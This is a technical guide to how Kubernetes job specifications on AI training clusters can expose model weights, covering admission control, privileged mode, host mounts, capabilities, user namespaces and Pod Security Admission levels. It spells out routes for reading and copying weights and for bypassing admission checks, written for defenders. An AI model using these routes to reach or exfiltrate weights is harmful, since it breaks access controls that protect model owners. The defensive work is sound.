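# Checking job specifications before they run: privileges, mounts, identities and network access on AI training clusters

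## What a job specification controls and where model weights can be read

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and many organisations use it to train and serve AI models. Programs run from container images, which are packaged file systems that contain a program and the libraries it needs. To train a model, a user submits a job specification, a structured text that lists the image, the command to run inside it, the stored files to mount, the identity to run under and the devices to attach.

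Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the training. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. To protect weights, administrators often start by allowing only signed images, because a signature ties the code to a builder they trust. But the signature doesn't limit what the code can access once it runs, and much of that depends on the job specification. This section covers which fields of the specification determine whether a job can read or copy weights, and which of those fields the cluster can check before the job starts.

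### Pods, nodes, namespaces and operators

Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* divides a cluster into a control plane, which manages the whole, and worker machines called nodes. The smallest thing that runs on a node is a pod: one or more containers that share a network address and volumes. (A volume is a directory that the cluster makes available inside a container.)

People rarely create pods one by one. They submit a larger object, such as a Job, that contains a pod template. A controller, a program that watches for objects of that type, then creates the pods from the template. Administrators can also add their own object types to Kubernetes, known as custom resources, and install a program called an operator for each, which watches the custom resources and creates pods and other objects from them. In the example in Kubernetes' *Operator pattern*, a user adds one short SampleDB object,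 and the operator sets up storage claims, the database's pods and a separate Job for the initial configuration. Training tools also use operators. For example, KubeRay turns a RayCluster object into the pods of a cluster for Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. A submitter may therefore create dozens of pods without writing out any of them.

Objects such as Jobs and pods belong to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that permissions and policies can be applied to. Teams that share a cluster commonly each have one or more namespaces. Namespaces also contain service accounts, the identities that pods use to call the Kubernetes API and, through bindings, cloud services. Kernel namespaces are an unrelated Linux feature that separates one container's processes from another's.

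### An example job

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an existing model. Its job runs a signed image containing PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, on four nodes with eight GPUs each. The GPUs exchange data by RDMA (remote direct memory access), by which machines read and write each other's memory over a fast network without passing through the kernel. The job reads one base checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and writes its results to its own directory. As a plain Kubernetes Job it looks roughly like this:

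```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: finetune
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  completions: 4
  parallelism: 4
  completionMode: Indexed
  template:                      # the pod template starts here
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: finetune
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example/pytorch-train@sha256:...
        command: ["torchrun"]
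        args: ["--nnodes=4", "--nproc-per-node=8", "/opt/train.py"]
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
            example.com/rdma: 1
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: base, mountPath: /base, readOnly: true}
        - {name: out, mountPath: /out}
      volumes:
      - name: base
        persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: base-checkpoint, readOnly: true}
      - name: out
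        persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: finetune-output}
```

The sketch leaves out the settings that let the four pods find one another. Each pod requests eight GPUs, so on nodes with eight GPUs, each pod gets its own node. A persistent volume claim is a pod's request for storage that outlives the pod. Here, one claim gives access to the base checkpoint and the other to the output directory.

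### One request, from the submitter to the GPU

Kubernetes (2026) announced version 1.37, the current release, on 26 August, and version 1.38 is due on 16 December according to the Kubernetes release calendar. A request takes the same path as in versions 1.35 and 1.36, whose documentation describes the stages in the same words.

When a user, Alice, submits a job, her client opens an encrypted connection to the API server, the control plane component that receives requests. The server first authenticates the request. According to Kubernetes' *Security*, the project's guide to securing a cluster, one or more modules examine the request, typically its headers or a client certificate, and either attach a username to it or reject it with status code 401. Kubernetes does not store user objects, so the name "alice" comes from an outside system that the administrators trust.

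The next step, authorization, checks the username, the action and the object against the cluster's policies. In this case, it checks whether Alice may create Jobs in `team-a`. If several authorization modules are active, approval from one is enough. Authorization doesn't examine the contents of the Job, so the result would be the same if Alice had added a line that mounts the node's own disk.

Admission control is the step at which the API server accepts, changes or refuses the request before storing it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission modules can read the contents of the object as well as the attributes that authorization uses. A refusal by any one module ends the request, whereas authorization needs only one module's approval. Some admission controllers are part of the API server, such as Pod Security Admission, which applies one of three published levels of pod restriction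 to a namespace. Others run as separate services that the API server consults. Admission control is designed to cover requests that create, change, delete or connect to objects, and the documentation notes that requests to read them bypass it. An admission rule can therefore stop a pod from mounting a Secret (the object type for passwords and keys), but only authorization can stop Alice from fetching that Secret through the API.

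After admission, the API server validates the Job and writes it to its store. No pod exists yet. The Job controller then reads the template and sends four more requests, one per pod. These pass through the same stages, but the requester is now the controller's service account, not Alice. A rule about who may ask for something therefore has to check the Job, while a rule about what a pod may contain can be applied when the pods are requested. The security guide warns against exempting a controller's account from pod restrictions, because doing so in effect exempts everyone who can create the objects that the controller turns into pods.

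The scheduler then assigns each pod without a node to a suitable one. The kubelet, an agent on every node, makes sure that the pod's containers run, using the container runtime to fetch images and start containers. If someone alters the pod, the change goes through admission too. Kubernetes' *Pods* lists the image among the fields that a user can change while a pod runs, and users with the right permission can also add a temporary container for debugging. Admission rules that cover only pod creation miss both changes.

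Some workloads and commands reach a node without passing through admission control. The kubelet can start "static" pods from its own configuration without going through the API server. A user with access to the `nodes/proxy` resource can run commands in a node's pods through the kubelet, bypassing both admission control and the audit log. Jobs sent directly to a running Ray cluster don't become separate Kubernetes objects, so admission control cannot check them.

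### Why the image check is not enough

Image checks usually happen at admission too. In an example from the documentation for Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, the cluster admits a signed test image and refuses an unsigned one. It also rewrites the pod to refer to the signed image by its digest, a hash of its contents, so that nobody can later swap in a different image under the same name. Block, the payments company, similarly aimed to be able to prove that a trusted build system had produced every image running on its clusters.

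Kubernetes (2023) pointed out that the node that pulls an image is not necessarily the machine that checked it, so an attacker who compromises the admission controller removes the protection from the whole cluster. As a remedy, it described verifying signatures in the container runtime on each node, which the CRI-O runtime was to support fully from version 1.28.

Moving the check to the node makes it harder to evade, but it still checks only which files the image contains. The larger problem is that the specification determines how those files are used. Kubernetes' *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container* explains that a `command` and `args` in the specification override the defaults in the image. In one of its examples, a container starts a shell and runs a loop written in the specification itself. A PyTorch image built for general training contains a Python interpreter and, in most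 cases, a shell. If Alice replaces `torchrun` with a shell command that copies `/base` somewhere else, the image's digest does not change and its signature remains valid. She could also leave the command unchanged and edit the training script it runs. Research teams often keep these scripts on a shared file system so that they can edit them without rebuilding the image, and mounted code is unsigned unless someone has arranged to sign it.

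Administrators could sign a narrow image with one fixed program and have an admission controller refuse every specification that sets a command or arguments. This rule suits a service that does only one thing, but it fits research badly because people submit training jobs to run new code. It also does not determine what the fixed program can reach, because other lines of the specification set its mounts and identity.

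This limits what any check of the specification can achieve. A rule can compare the name of a claim with a list of permitted names, but it cannot predict what a Python program will do with the files behind that claim. Useful checks therefore cover what a job can access, on the assumption that its code may do anything.

### Where the weights sit

By the time the example job has finished its first training step, the base checkpoint exists in several copies. The master copy typically sits in object storage, a service that keeps files in named buckets and serves them over the network. Another copy is probably on a shared file system that many nodes can mount, and the job reaches it through a persistent volume. Rereading 140 gigabytes after every restart is slow, so clusters often cache the checkpoint on the nodes' local disks. The training processes hold weights in ordinary memory while they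 load or save them, and the GPUs hold the copy being trained, which large jobs split across devices. The job also writes a fine-tuned model to its output directory, and that model contains most of what made the base model valuable.

| Place | What a reader would find | Fields that can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Checkpoint files in buckets | `serviceAccountName`, through a cloud role; Secrets that hold access keys |
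| Shared file system | The same files, often beside other teams' | `volumes`, through a claim, a storage driver or a direct network mount |
| Persistent volume | One checkpoint, or a whole directory of them | `persistentVolumeClaim.claimName` |
| Node cache | Copies that may outlast the job that made them | `hostPath`, which mounts part of the node's disk; `privileged` |
| Process memory | Weights during loading and saving | `hostPID`, `privileged`, some added capabilities |
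| GPU memory | The part of the model on each device | The devices that a container receives; `privileged` |

### Three routes to them

A job can read weights directly without any attack, because the cluster grants the mount or identity that the job requests. In the example, changing `base-checkpoint` to the name of another claim in `team-a` gives the job a different model to read. Changing `serviceAccountName` gives it whatever that account may fetch, which can include an entire bucket. Authorization does not prevent either change. As the Kubernetes project acknowledges, permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants access to the Secrets and persistent volumes that pods there can mount, and to the API rights of every service account in it. The project calls boundaries inside a namespace weak and advises administrators to put resources that need different levels of trust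 in different namespaces. A pod cannot name a claim in another namespace, but this does little for a team that keeps twenty checkpoints in one namespace and has thirty people submitting jobs to it.

A job can also reach model weights indirectly, through its node. Containers on a node share one Linux kernel, so the boundary between them is weaker than between virtual machines, and several specification fields weaken it further. A privileged pod can use its rights to gain access to the node. A pod with unrestricted access to the node's file system can read other containers' data and misuse the credentials of system services such as the kubelet. Once a job controls its node, it can reach its neighbours' caches, memory and credentials, whatever claims its own specification named. Reserving nodes for one team only partly reduces the harm, because an attacker may use the kubelet's permissions to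 move to other nodes.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that took this route. A malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing worker. From there the intruder gained node-level access, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials. It did not report stolen weights, but credentials of this kind can give access to the storage buckets that hold them. The company's response included stricter admission controls.

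The remaining route is copying the weights out, which requires one of the other two routes first, since a job can only send what it can read. At ten gigabits per second, copying 140 gigabytes out of a cluster takes about two minutes. By default, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can communicate with every other pod, without encryption. Administrators can restrict this with network policies, but a policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it. Copying within the cluster can also widen access to the weights. The example job is allowed to write to `/out`, so if more people can read that directory than can read `/base`, copying the weights from `/base` to `/out` gives more people access to them.

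### What kinds of evidence there are

The platforms' own documentation is the fullest evidence on these fields and comes first. It covers, in turn, privileges on the node, Pod Security Admission, GPU and RDMA devices, service accounts, storage, the network, and the pod templates inside Kubeflow, KubeRay and Volcano jobs. Documentation describes how a cluster treats a field when the software works as intended. Because software does not always work as intended, laboratory tests come next, including escapes from GPU containers with ordinary settings. Surveys of published configurations then give some idea of which settings projects recommend or ship, though private clusters may differ. Incidents come last, with attacks on Ray clusters followed by a more detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion. There are few incidents, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the victims.

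## Privileges and host access: what each field gives a container over its node

A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes that run under restrictions set by the container runtime. The runtime gives the processes their own kernel namespaces, so they see only their own process list, network interfaces and file system. It also withholds most of the root user's powers and hides some of the kernel's files. On nodes with AppArmor or SELinux, which limit the files and other resources a process may use, it applies a policy from one of them as well. The user ID normally stays the same, however, so a process that runs as root in a container also has root's user ID on the node. An attacker who breaks out of such a container is root on the node (Kubernetes, 2026).

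Fields in the pod specification can lift these restrictions. A few are enough on their own to let a job read the weights of other jobs on the same node. Others allow this only when combined with another field or a kernel flaw.

### Privileged mode

A container with `privileged: true` loses nearly all of its restrictions. According to Kubernetes, it runs without a seccomp profile (a filter on the kernel calls that a process may make), ignores any AppArmor profile and runs in SELinux's unconfined domain. It also receives every capability, the separate powers that make up root's rights in Linux. The container runs without a seccomp profile even if its specification sets one, so a rule that only checks whether the specification sets a profile would accept the container. The runtime also gives the container access to the node's device files, including those for its disks and all of its GPUs, however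 many the job requested.

A privileged container keeps its own kernel namespaces and lists only its own processes, but this gives little protection because a program inside it can mount the node's disk. Privileged mode alone is enough to reach cached checkpoints, other pods' credentials and weights in memory.

Running a privileged container as an ordinary user gives only limited protection. Its processes start without the extra capabilities, but privileged mode forces `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to true. The processes can then regain those capabilities through any program in the image that runs as root when an ordinary user starts it, such as `sudo`.

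The Kubernetes project advises granting a container the specific capability it needs and using privileged mode only when no capability is enough. It lists hardware access as one use of privileged mode, and this is a likely reason for a training job to request it. GPU jobs can usually get their devices without privileged mode, through a device plugin, which is a program on the node that assigns hardware to containers.

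### Sharing the node's kernel namespaces

Three fields place a pod in the node's own kernel namespaces instead of new ones.

With `hostPID: true`, a container sees every process on the node, including other teams' training jobs. Any user can normally read a process's command line under `/proc`, where Linux publishes information about each process. To read a process's environment variables or its view of the file system, the reader must either have the same user ID and at least the same capabilities as the target, or hold the SYS_PTRACE capability. Two containers that both run as root with default capabilities meet the first condition. `hostPID` alone can therefore let one team's job read another team's mounted checkpoint and any access keys in its environment, though different user IDs or separate SELinux labels would prevent this. Reading another job's memory is harder, because several Linux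 distributions allow a process to read only its own descendants' memory unless it has SYS_PTRACE.

The field `hostIPC` gives a container access to the node's shared memory, a region that several processes can use at once. PyTorch's data-loading workers use shared memory to pass batches to the training process, and many jobs need more than the 64 megabytes a container usually gets. Setting `hostIPC` is a quick way around that limit. Other pods keep their own shared memory unless they also set the field, so a job gains access to weights only if another pod that sets it, or a program on the node itself, keeps them there. A memory-backed `emptyDir`, a scratch volume that Kubernetes holds in RAM, can provide enough shared memory without sharing it between pods.

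A pod with `hostNetwork: true` uses the node's own network addresses and interfaces, so it can connect to services that accept connections only from the node itself. If it runs as root, it can usually also record the packets that cross those interfaces, because the default capabilities of common runtimes include NET_RAW, which permits raw network access. If another pod on the node loads a checkpoint over unencrypted NFS, a protocol for shared file systems, the recorded packets contain the weights. RDMA transfers are harder to record this way because they bypass the kernel. Whether `hostNetwork` alone is enough to capture another pod's weights therefore depends on how the cluster moves its checkpoints.

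The published pod levels forbid all three fields at baseline and above.

### Directories on the node

A job can read a node's checkpoint cache through a `hostPath` volume, which mounts a file or directory of the node into the pod. Such a volume might look like this:

```yaml
volumes:
- name: cache
  hostPath: {path: /mnt/nvme/models, type: Directory}
```

What the job can read depends on the path. The locations below are typical of nodes that run containerd, a widely used container runtime, but some distributions put them elsewhere.

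| Path on the node | What a job would find there |
|---|---|
| `/var/lib/kubelet/pods` | A directory for each pod on the node, with its service account token, mounted Secrets, scratch volumes and persistent volumes |
| `/var/lib/kubelet/pki` | The kubelet's own key and certificate |
| `/run/containerd/containerd.sock` | The socket through which programs give the container runtime commands |
| `/var/lib/containerd` | Unpacked images and the files that containers have written, including checkpoints downloaded outside any volume |
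| `/mnt/nvme/models` (set by each site) | Cached checkpoints, possibly from several teams |

Kubernetes keeps Secrets and service account tokens in memory-backed file systems, so they never reach the node's disk. However, the kubelet mounts those file systems below its own directory, and a `hostPath` volume that covers the directory includes the ones that exist when the pod starts. Such a volume may later expose model weights too. Kubernetes 1.37 introduced alpha support for saving a running pod and restoring it later, and a saved training process would contain whatever weights it held in memory.

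Making the mount read-only does not prevent weight theft, because stealing weights only requires reading them. Kubernetes advises care with both read-only and writable `hostPath` volumes, since either kind can expose the kubelet's credentials or the runtime's socket. A program can still connect to the socket through a read-only mount, because connecting doesn't count as writing to the file system. It may then start new containers or interact with running ones.

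File permissions still apply inside the mount. The kubelet's directories are normally closed to ordinary users, so a container that doesn't run as root gains little from mounting them. Model caches are more open because many jobs need to read them. A `hostPath` volume by itself is therefore enough to expose a sensitive directory to a container running as root, or a cache to a job whose user may read it. SELinux can refuse access in either case if the node enforces it.

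Administrators who can't forbid `hostPath` altogether may list permitted paths instead. The Kubernetes documentation says this works only if all mounts of those paths are read-only, because a container with a writable mount may be able to get around the restriction. For example, *Disallow Host Path*, from Nirmata, which sells Kubernetes policy tools, says a pod that mounts `/var/log` could reach private SSH keys or service account tokens by placing symbolic links (files that point to other paths) in that directory. But the Kubernetes documentation lists a log collector with a read-only mount of `/var/log` among the legitimate uses of `hostPath`.

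The same host path can be acceptable in one job and dangerous in another, depending on whether it is mounted read-only. The path is listed under `volumes`, but each container sets `readOnly` in its own list of mounts, so a rule has to match the two for every container in the pod, including those that run only at startup. It also has to catch parent directories, because mounting `/run` exposes the runtime's socket just as mounting the socket itself does. If the rule matches path prefixes as plain text, allowing `/mnt/nvme/team-a` may also allow `/mnt/nvme/team-archive`. Even a correct rule checks only the path, and the files at that path can differ from node to node.

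For caches, Kubernetes recommends a `local` persistent volume instead. An administrator registers the directory and its node once, and the submitter names a claim but cannot choose a path. Unless the site installs a separate cleanup tool, someone has to clean up the old data by hand.

### Capabilities

Every container runtime starts containers with a limited set of capabilities. Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container* shows the set for an ordinary container as the hexadecimal number `a80425fb`, in which each binary digit stands for one capability. Fourteen are set, including DAC_OVERRIDE, which lets root ignore file permissions; SETUID and SETGID, which let it switch to another user or group; and NET_RAW. Some runtimes grant fewer capabilities.

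A specification can add capabilities to this set or drop them. The Kubernetes guide adds NET_ADMIN and SYS_TIME to a second container, which changes the number to `aa0435fb`, with two more bits set. Dropping everything with `drop: ["ALL"]` is safer than relying on the default. The published baseline level doesn't allow a container to add NET_RAW, but a container that adds nothing still has it by default.

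Four capabilities outside the default set deserve particular attention on clusters that hold weights.

SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, including mounting file systems, that reviewers should treat it like privileged mode. Like privileged mode, it forces `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to true. Seccomp offers less protection here because the default profiles of common runtimes permit more kernel calls when a container has this capability. AppArmor may still block mounts on some nodes, but SYS_ADMIN alone comes close enough to giving a container access to its node that a training job should not have it.

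DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process skip permission checks when it reads files and directories. It also allows a kernel call that opens a file by an identifier instead of a path. The identifier can refer to a file outside the directories the container mounts, so this capability can expose the node's disk without any `hostPath` volume.

SYS_PTRACE lets a process inspect and change other processes, including their memory. In a normal pod, it reaches only the processes the container can already see. Combined with `hostPID`, it reaches every process on the node, including training processes with weights in memory. A reviewer who checks the two fields separately may find each one reasonable, since debugging tools commonly request both.

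NET_ADMIN lets a process change network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. These changes stay within the pod's own network unless the pod also sets `hostNetwork`. The job can then change the node's firewall, which many network plugins use to enforce network policies. Having both does little to help a job read weights, but it can let the job remove the rules that would stop it from sending them out.

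All of this assumes a container that runs as root. When a container starts as an ordinary user, Kubernetes adds the listed capabilities to the maximum its processes may obtain, but the processes don't start with them. The capabilities take effect only if the image contains a program that raises its own rights.

### User IDs, group IDs and privilege escalation

If a specification sets `runAsNonRoot: true`, the kubelet refuses to start a container whose user ID is 0. `runAsUser` sets the ID and overrides the one in the image. A container running as an ordinary user can't open the kubelet's directories and doesn't have the default capabilities, which makes several of the routes above harder to use.

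Running as root also matters on shared storage, even when the job has no access to its node. Suppose twenty teams keep checkpoints in separate directories of one file system, each readable only by that team's members. A root container that mounts the whole file system can use DAC_OVERRIDE to ignore those permissions and read another team's weights, unless the storage server itself restricts root.

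Forbidding root doesn't fix this, because `runAsUser` accepts any other number. A submitter who knows the ID of a colleague on another team can enter it and read that colleague's files. Of the published levels, only restricted limits the field, and it refuses only the value 0. A cluster that relies on file permissions to separate teams needs its own admission rule that ties each namespace or submitter to particular user and group IDs.

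Groups raise a less visible version of the same problem. If a specification sets `runAsUser` but omits `runAsGroup`, the process runs with root's group. Kubernetes also adds any groups that the image's `/etc/group` file lists for the user, which its documentation warns can cause security problems with volumes. Setting `supplementalGroupsPolicy` to `Strict` prevents these additions; the field has been in beta and available by default since version 1.33. Without that setting, an admission rule may approve the groups in the specification while the image adds others.

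When a pod sets another group field, `fsGroup`, and mounts a volume that supports it, Kubernetes by default changes the group ownership of everything in the volume to that group. A job with the wrong `fsGroup` could therefore open a team's checkpoint to people outside the team.

`allowPrivilegeEscalation` controls whether a process can gain more rights than the process that started it. Setting it to false stops programs such as `sudo` from turning an ordinary user into root. Leaving it at its default matters if the image contains such a program and the job has something that only root can exploit, such as a `hostPath` volume with the kubelet's files. The default does not give access to weights by itself.

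### User namespaces

A pod with `hostUsers: false` gets its own user namespace, a kernel namespace for user IDs, so root inside the pod is an ordinary user on the node. The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026. It is available by default, but a pod that omits the field still shares the node's user IDs.

Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* describes how the kubelet gives each pod its own block of 65,536 user IDs, above the range that the node's own users normally occupy. Root in one pod might be user 131072 on the node, and root in the next pod user 196608. A process that escapes from its container therefore has few rights over the node or other pods. The pod's capabilities also apply only inside its user namespace, so SYS_ADMIN covers only resources within it, and SYS_MODULE, which normally lets a process load code into the kernel, has no effect.

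There is some evidence that user namespaces help against real flaws. Kubernetes (2025) linked demonstrations in which they mitigated CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the program that many runtimes use to start containers, and CVE-2022-0492, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The project also cites CVE-2021-25741, which could let a pod read arbitrary files on the node. With separate user IDs, the pod would no longer match the owner of most of those files. The demonstrations come from people who worked on the feature and concern flaws that were already known. Their post qualifies its description of the protection with "modulo bugs, of course".

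User namespaces protect files that the job mounts much less. Kubernetes translates the IDs on volumes so that a pod reads and writes files as though it had no user namespace, and according to the documentation this includes `hostPath` volumes. Root in such a pod can still read root's files on the node through a `hostPath` mount, and a wrong `runAsUser` on a shared file system is just as harmful as it would be without a user namespace. Clusters should therefore use `hostUsers: false` as a second barrier behind the rules on mounts and user IDs.

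Training clusters may also have trouble adopting user namespaces. Every file system that the pod mounts must support ID translation. Common Linux file systems such as ext4 and XFS do, but the Linux NFS client does not, so these pods cannot mount NFS volumes. In practice, a node also needs Linux 6.3 or later and a recent runtime, such as containerd 2.0 with runc 1.2.

Pods with user namespaces can't use `hostPID`, `hostIPC`, `hostNetwork` or raw block devices. *KEP-5607*, a Kubernetes design proposal, would allow `hostNetwork` with user namespaces, which would help training jobs that need the node's network for speed. The feature would be off by default in alpha, and the NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN capabilities would still be restricted.

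The similarly named `KubeletInUserNamespace` feature, which moved to beta in Kubernetes 1.37, runs the kubelet and other node software as an ordinary user. It doesn't put any pod in a user namespace.

### Seccomp, hidden kernel files and flaws in the kernel

The remaining fields reduce how much kernel code a container can reach. Omitting them does not by itself give a job access to model weights, because an attacker would also need a flaw in that code.

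The `seccompProfile` field offers three choices. `RuntimeDefault` uses the filter that comes with the container runtime, `Localhost` uses a filter file on the node, and `Unconfined` uses none. If the specification sets no profile, the container runs without one unless an administrator has enabled a default in the kubelet. An admission rule can check the type in the specification, but for `Localhost` the specification gives only the file's name, not its contents, so administrators also need to control the files.

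The Kubernetes project notes, for example, that a profile can block `unshare`, a kernel call that attackers used to exploit CVE-2022-0185, but that attackers can still exploit flaws in the calls a profile allows. For stronger isolation, the project suggests a sandbox such as gVisor, which puts another layer between the container and the node's kernel. It cautions that sandboxes may have compatibility issues with GPUs, which makes this advice less useful for training jobs.

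The `procMount` field, stable since version 1.36, controls which kernel files the runtime hides or makes read-only. By default, a container cannot read `/proc/kcore` (the kernel's memory) or `/proc/keys` (a list of stored keys), and it cannot write to `/proc/sys` (kernel settings). `Unmasked` removes these limits. It is mainly for running containers inside a container, and a training job has no obvious need for it. Current releases accept `Unmasked` only with `hostUsers: false`, but versions 1.12 to 1.29 did not enforce this.

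Documentation cannot show whether any of these restrictions would stop a skilled attacker. Microsoft's *secure container access*, part of the documentation for its managed Kubernetes service, says that Kubernetes is not completely safe when tenants may be hostile to one another. For such workloads, it recommends trusting only a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, and using physically isolated clusters. This advice applies even when all the fields are set well, and some container escapes in laboratory tests needed none of the dangerous fields.

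### Settings for the example job

The fine-tuning job from the introduction needs no extra rights over its node to run PyTorch. These additions to its pod template set the fields explicitly:

```yaml
spec:
  hostUsers: false               # omit if a volume uses NFS
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20017             # an ID that belongs to team-a
    runAsGroup: 20017
    supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict
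    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: trainer
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: shm, mountPath: /dev/shm}
  volumes:
  - name: shm
    emptyDir: {medium: Memory, sizeLimit: 64Gi}
```

The `shm` volume gives the data-loading workers enough shared memory without `hostIPC`. The original job's other mounts and volumes stay. The template leaves out `privileged`, `hostPID`, `hostNetwork` and `hostPath` because omitting them is the safe setting. An admission rule should reject jobs that use these fields and require the lines above, or add those lines if they are missing.

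Two of the settings may need changes. The RDMA software on some clusters needs the IPC_LOCK capability, which lets a process keep its memory from being moved to disk. An administrator can add it back without exposing model weights, because it gives no access to other jobs' data. The user namespace needs testing on one node with the cluster's storage, GPU and RDMA drivers. If the base checkpoint is on NFS, the pod won't start until the team removes `hostUsers: false` or moves the checkpoint to a file system that supports user namespaces.

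## Pod Security Admission: what its three levels check and what training jobs are exempted from

Pod Security Admission, a controller built into Kubernetes, can refuse most of the settings that give a job access to its node: privileged mode, the node's kernel namespaces, `hostPath` volumes and the stronger capabilities. An administrator turns it on by labelling a namespace with one of three levels. The levels are fixed, so an administrator can't add a capability to one or drop a check from another. This causes most of the trouble with training jobs, because a job that needs even one setting the middle level forbids has to run in a namespace where the controller checks nothing.

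### Why the levels are fixed

Kubernetes used to have a configurable controller for pod security. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022) traces it to security context constraints, a feature of Red Hat's OpenShift platform, and says it was added to Kubernetes in 2016. Administrators wrote policies listing the permitted values of each field, then used authorization rules to control who could use each policy.

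Under PodSecurityPolicy, a policy applied if either the user who requested the pod or the pod's service account had permission to use it. When a user submitted a Job, the Job controller requested the pods, so the user's permission didn't count. Administrators therefore gave the permission to service accounts, and anyone who could run a pod under such an account got its privileges too. Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), the design proposal for the replacement, lists this either-or authorization among the reasons for abandoning PodSecurityPolicy.

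PodSecurityPolicy was hard to introduce. Once an administrator enabled it, the cluster refused every pod that no policy covered, and there was no trial mode to find those pods in advance. Some policies changed pods as well as checking them, and users couldn't easily predict when. *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (Sable, 2021) reports that administrators often granted more than they meant to and struggled to find out which policy applied to a pod. Kubernetes deprecated the feature in version 1.21 and removed it in 1.25.

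The project's developers concluded that most users needed only two or three policies, so they wrote three and built them into the new controller. They also decided that the controller should never change a pod, so if a job lacks a setting that its level requires, the submitter or another controller has to add it.

### What baseline and restricted check

The privileged level has no restrictions. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* describes baseline as preventing known privilege escalations while accepting a pod with default settings, and restricted as following current best practice, with some loss of compatibility. The table gives the values each level accepts. The checks cover every container in the pod, including those that run only at startup and those that users add for debugging.

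| Control | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| `privileged` | Unset or false | Same |
| `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC` | Unset or false | Same |
| Added capabilities | For files: CHOWN, FOWNER, DAC_OVERRIDE, FSETID, SETFCAP, MKNOD, SYS_CHROOT. For user IDs and process rights: SETUID, SETGID, SETPCAP. Others: KILL, AUDIT_WRITE, NET_BIND_SERVICE | NET_BIND_SERVICE only |
| Dropped capabilities | Not checked | Must include ALL |
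| Volume types | Anything except `hostPath` | `configMap`, `csi`, `downwardAPI`, `emptyDir`, `ephemeral`, `persistentVolumeClaim`, `projected`, `secret` |
| Ports opened on the node (`hostPort`) | Unset | Same |
| `host` in health probes and lifecycle hooks (since 1.34) | Unset or empty | Same |
| Seccomp profile | Unset, `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` | `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost`; must be set |
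| AppArmor profile | Unset, `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` | Same |
| SELinux options | Type unset or one of four container types; user and role unset; any level | Same |
| `procMount` | Unset or `Default` | Same |
| Kernel settings (`sysctls`) | `kernel.shm_rmid_forced` and nine `net.ipv4` settings | Same |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | Not checked | Must be false |
| `runAsNonRoot` | Not checked | Must be true |
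| `runAsUser` | Not checked | Unset or any number except 0 |
| Windows `hostProcess` | Unset or false | Same |

The fine-tuning job as Alice first wrote it passes baseline but fails restricted, because it doesn't set `runAsNonRoot`, doesn't drop its capabilities, doesn't set a seccomp profile and leaves `allowPrivilegeEscalation` at its default. With the security settings added to its template, it passes both levels.

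The baseline level lets a pod mount an NFS export directly by giving the server's address and a path. If the pod runs as root, and the server accepts the node's connections and doesn't restrict root, the pod can read every team's checkpoints on that export. The restricted level doesn't allow `nfs` volumes, so pods have to request this storage through a claim that an administrator can control.

### Labels, modes and versions

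Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes, and a namespace can set a different level for each. In `enforce` mode, the API server refuses pods that violate the level. In `warn` mode it accepts them and shows the user a warning, and in `audit` mode it accepts them and adds a note to the audit log. Alice's namespace might have these labels:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
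  name: team-a
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.37
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit: restricted
```

Here her first version of the job would run, and she would see a warning that lists what restricted requires.

The `enforce` mode applies only to pods. If the namespace enforced the restricted level, the API server would still accept Alice's Job but would reject each pod that the Job controller tried to create. She would see a Job with no pods and would have to look in its events for the reason. The other two modes also check pod templates in eight built-in types, including Job and Deployment, so with a `warn` label on the namespace she would see a warning when she submitted the Job. They do not check custom resources such as a RayCluster, so users who submit one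 get no warning.

The version label pins a level to its definition in one Kubernetes release. Without it, the newest definition applies, so an upgraded cluster may reject pods that used to run. Pinning prevents this but also leaves out new checks. For example, the check on the `host` field in health probes was added to baseline in 1.34, so it doesn't apply in a namespace pinned to 1.33.

A namespace without labels gets the privileged level unless the administrator has set another default in the API server's configuration file. The Kubernetes design proposal acknowledges that a stricter default would be safer, but uses this one so that clusters can adopt the feature without breaking. Under this default, Pod Security Admission doesn't protect a new team's namespace on a training cluster until someone labels it. Anyone who is allowed to edit a namespace can also lower its level, so people who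 submit jobs shouldn't have that permission.

Raising a level doesn't stop pods that are already running, so a long training run that started in privileged mode keeps its privileges until its pods restart. When an administrator changes the `enforce` label, the controller checks existing pods against the new level and returns warnings about any that violate it. This check covers at most 3,000 pods and lasts at most one second. A dry run gives the same warnings without changing anything, so administrators can use it to find the jobs that would break.

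### Exempting users, namespaces and runtime classes

An administrator can also exempt requests by listing user names, namespaces or runtime classes in the API server's configuration file. The controller skips all three modes for any request that matches, but records the exemption in the audit log.

User exemptions are of limited use because controllers create most pods. Exempting a user covers only the pods that user creates directly, while exempting a controller or operator exempts everyone who can submit work to it. A namespace exemption has the same effect as an `enforce: privileged` label, except that it also removes warnings and audit notes.

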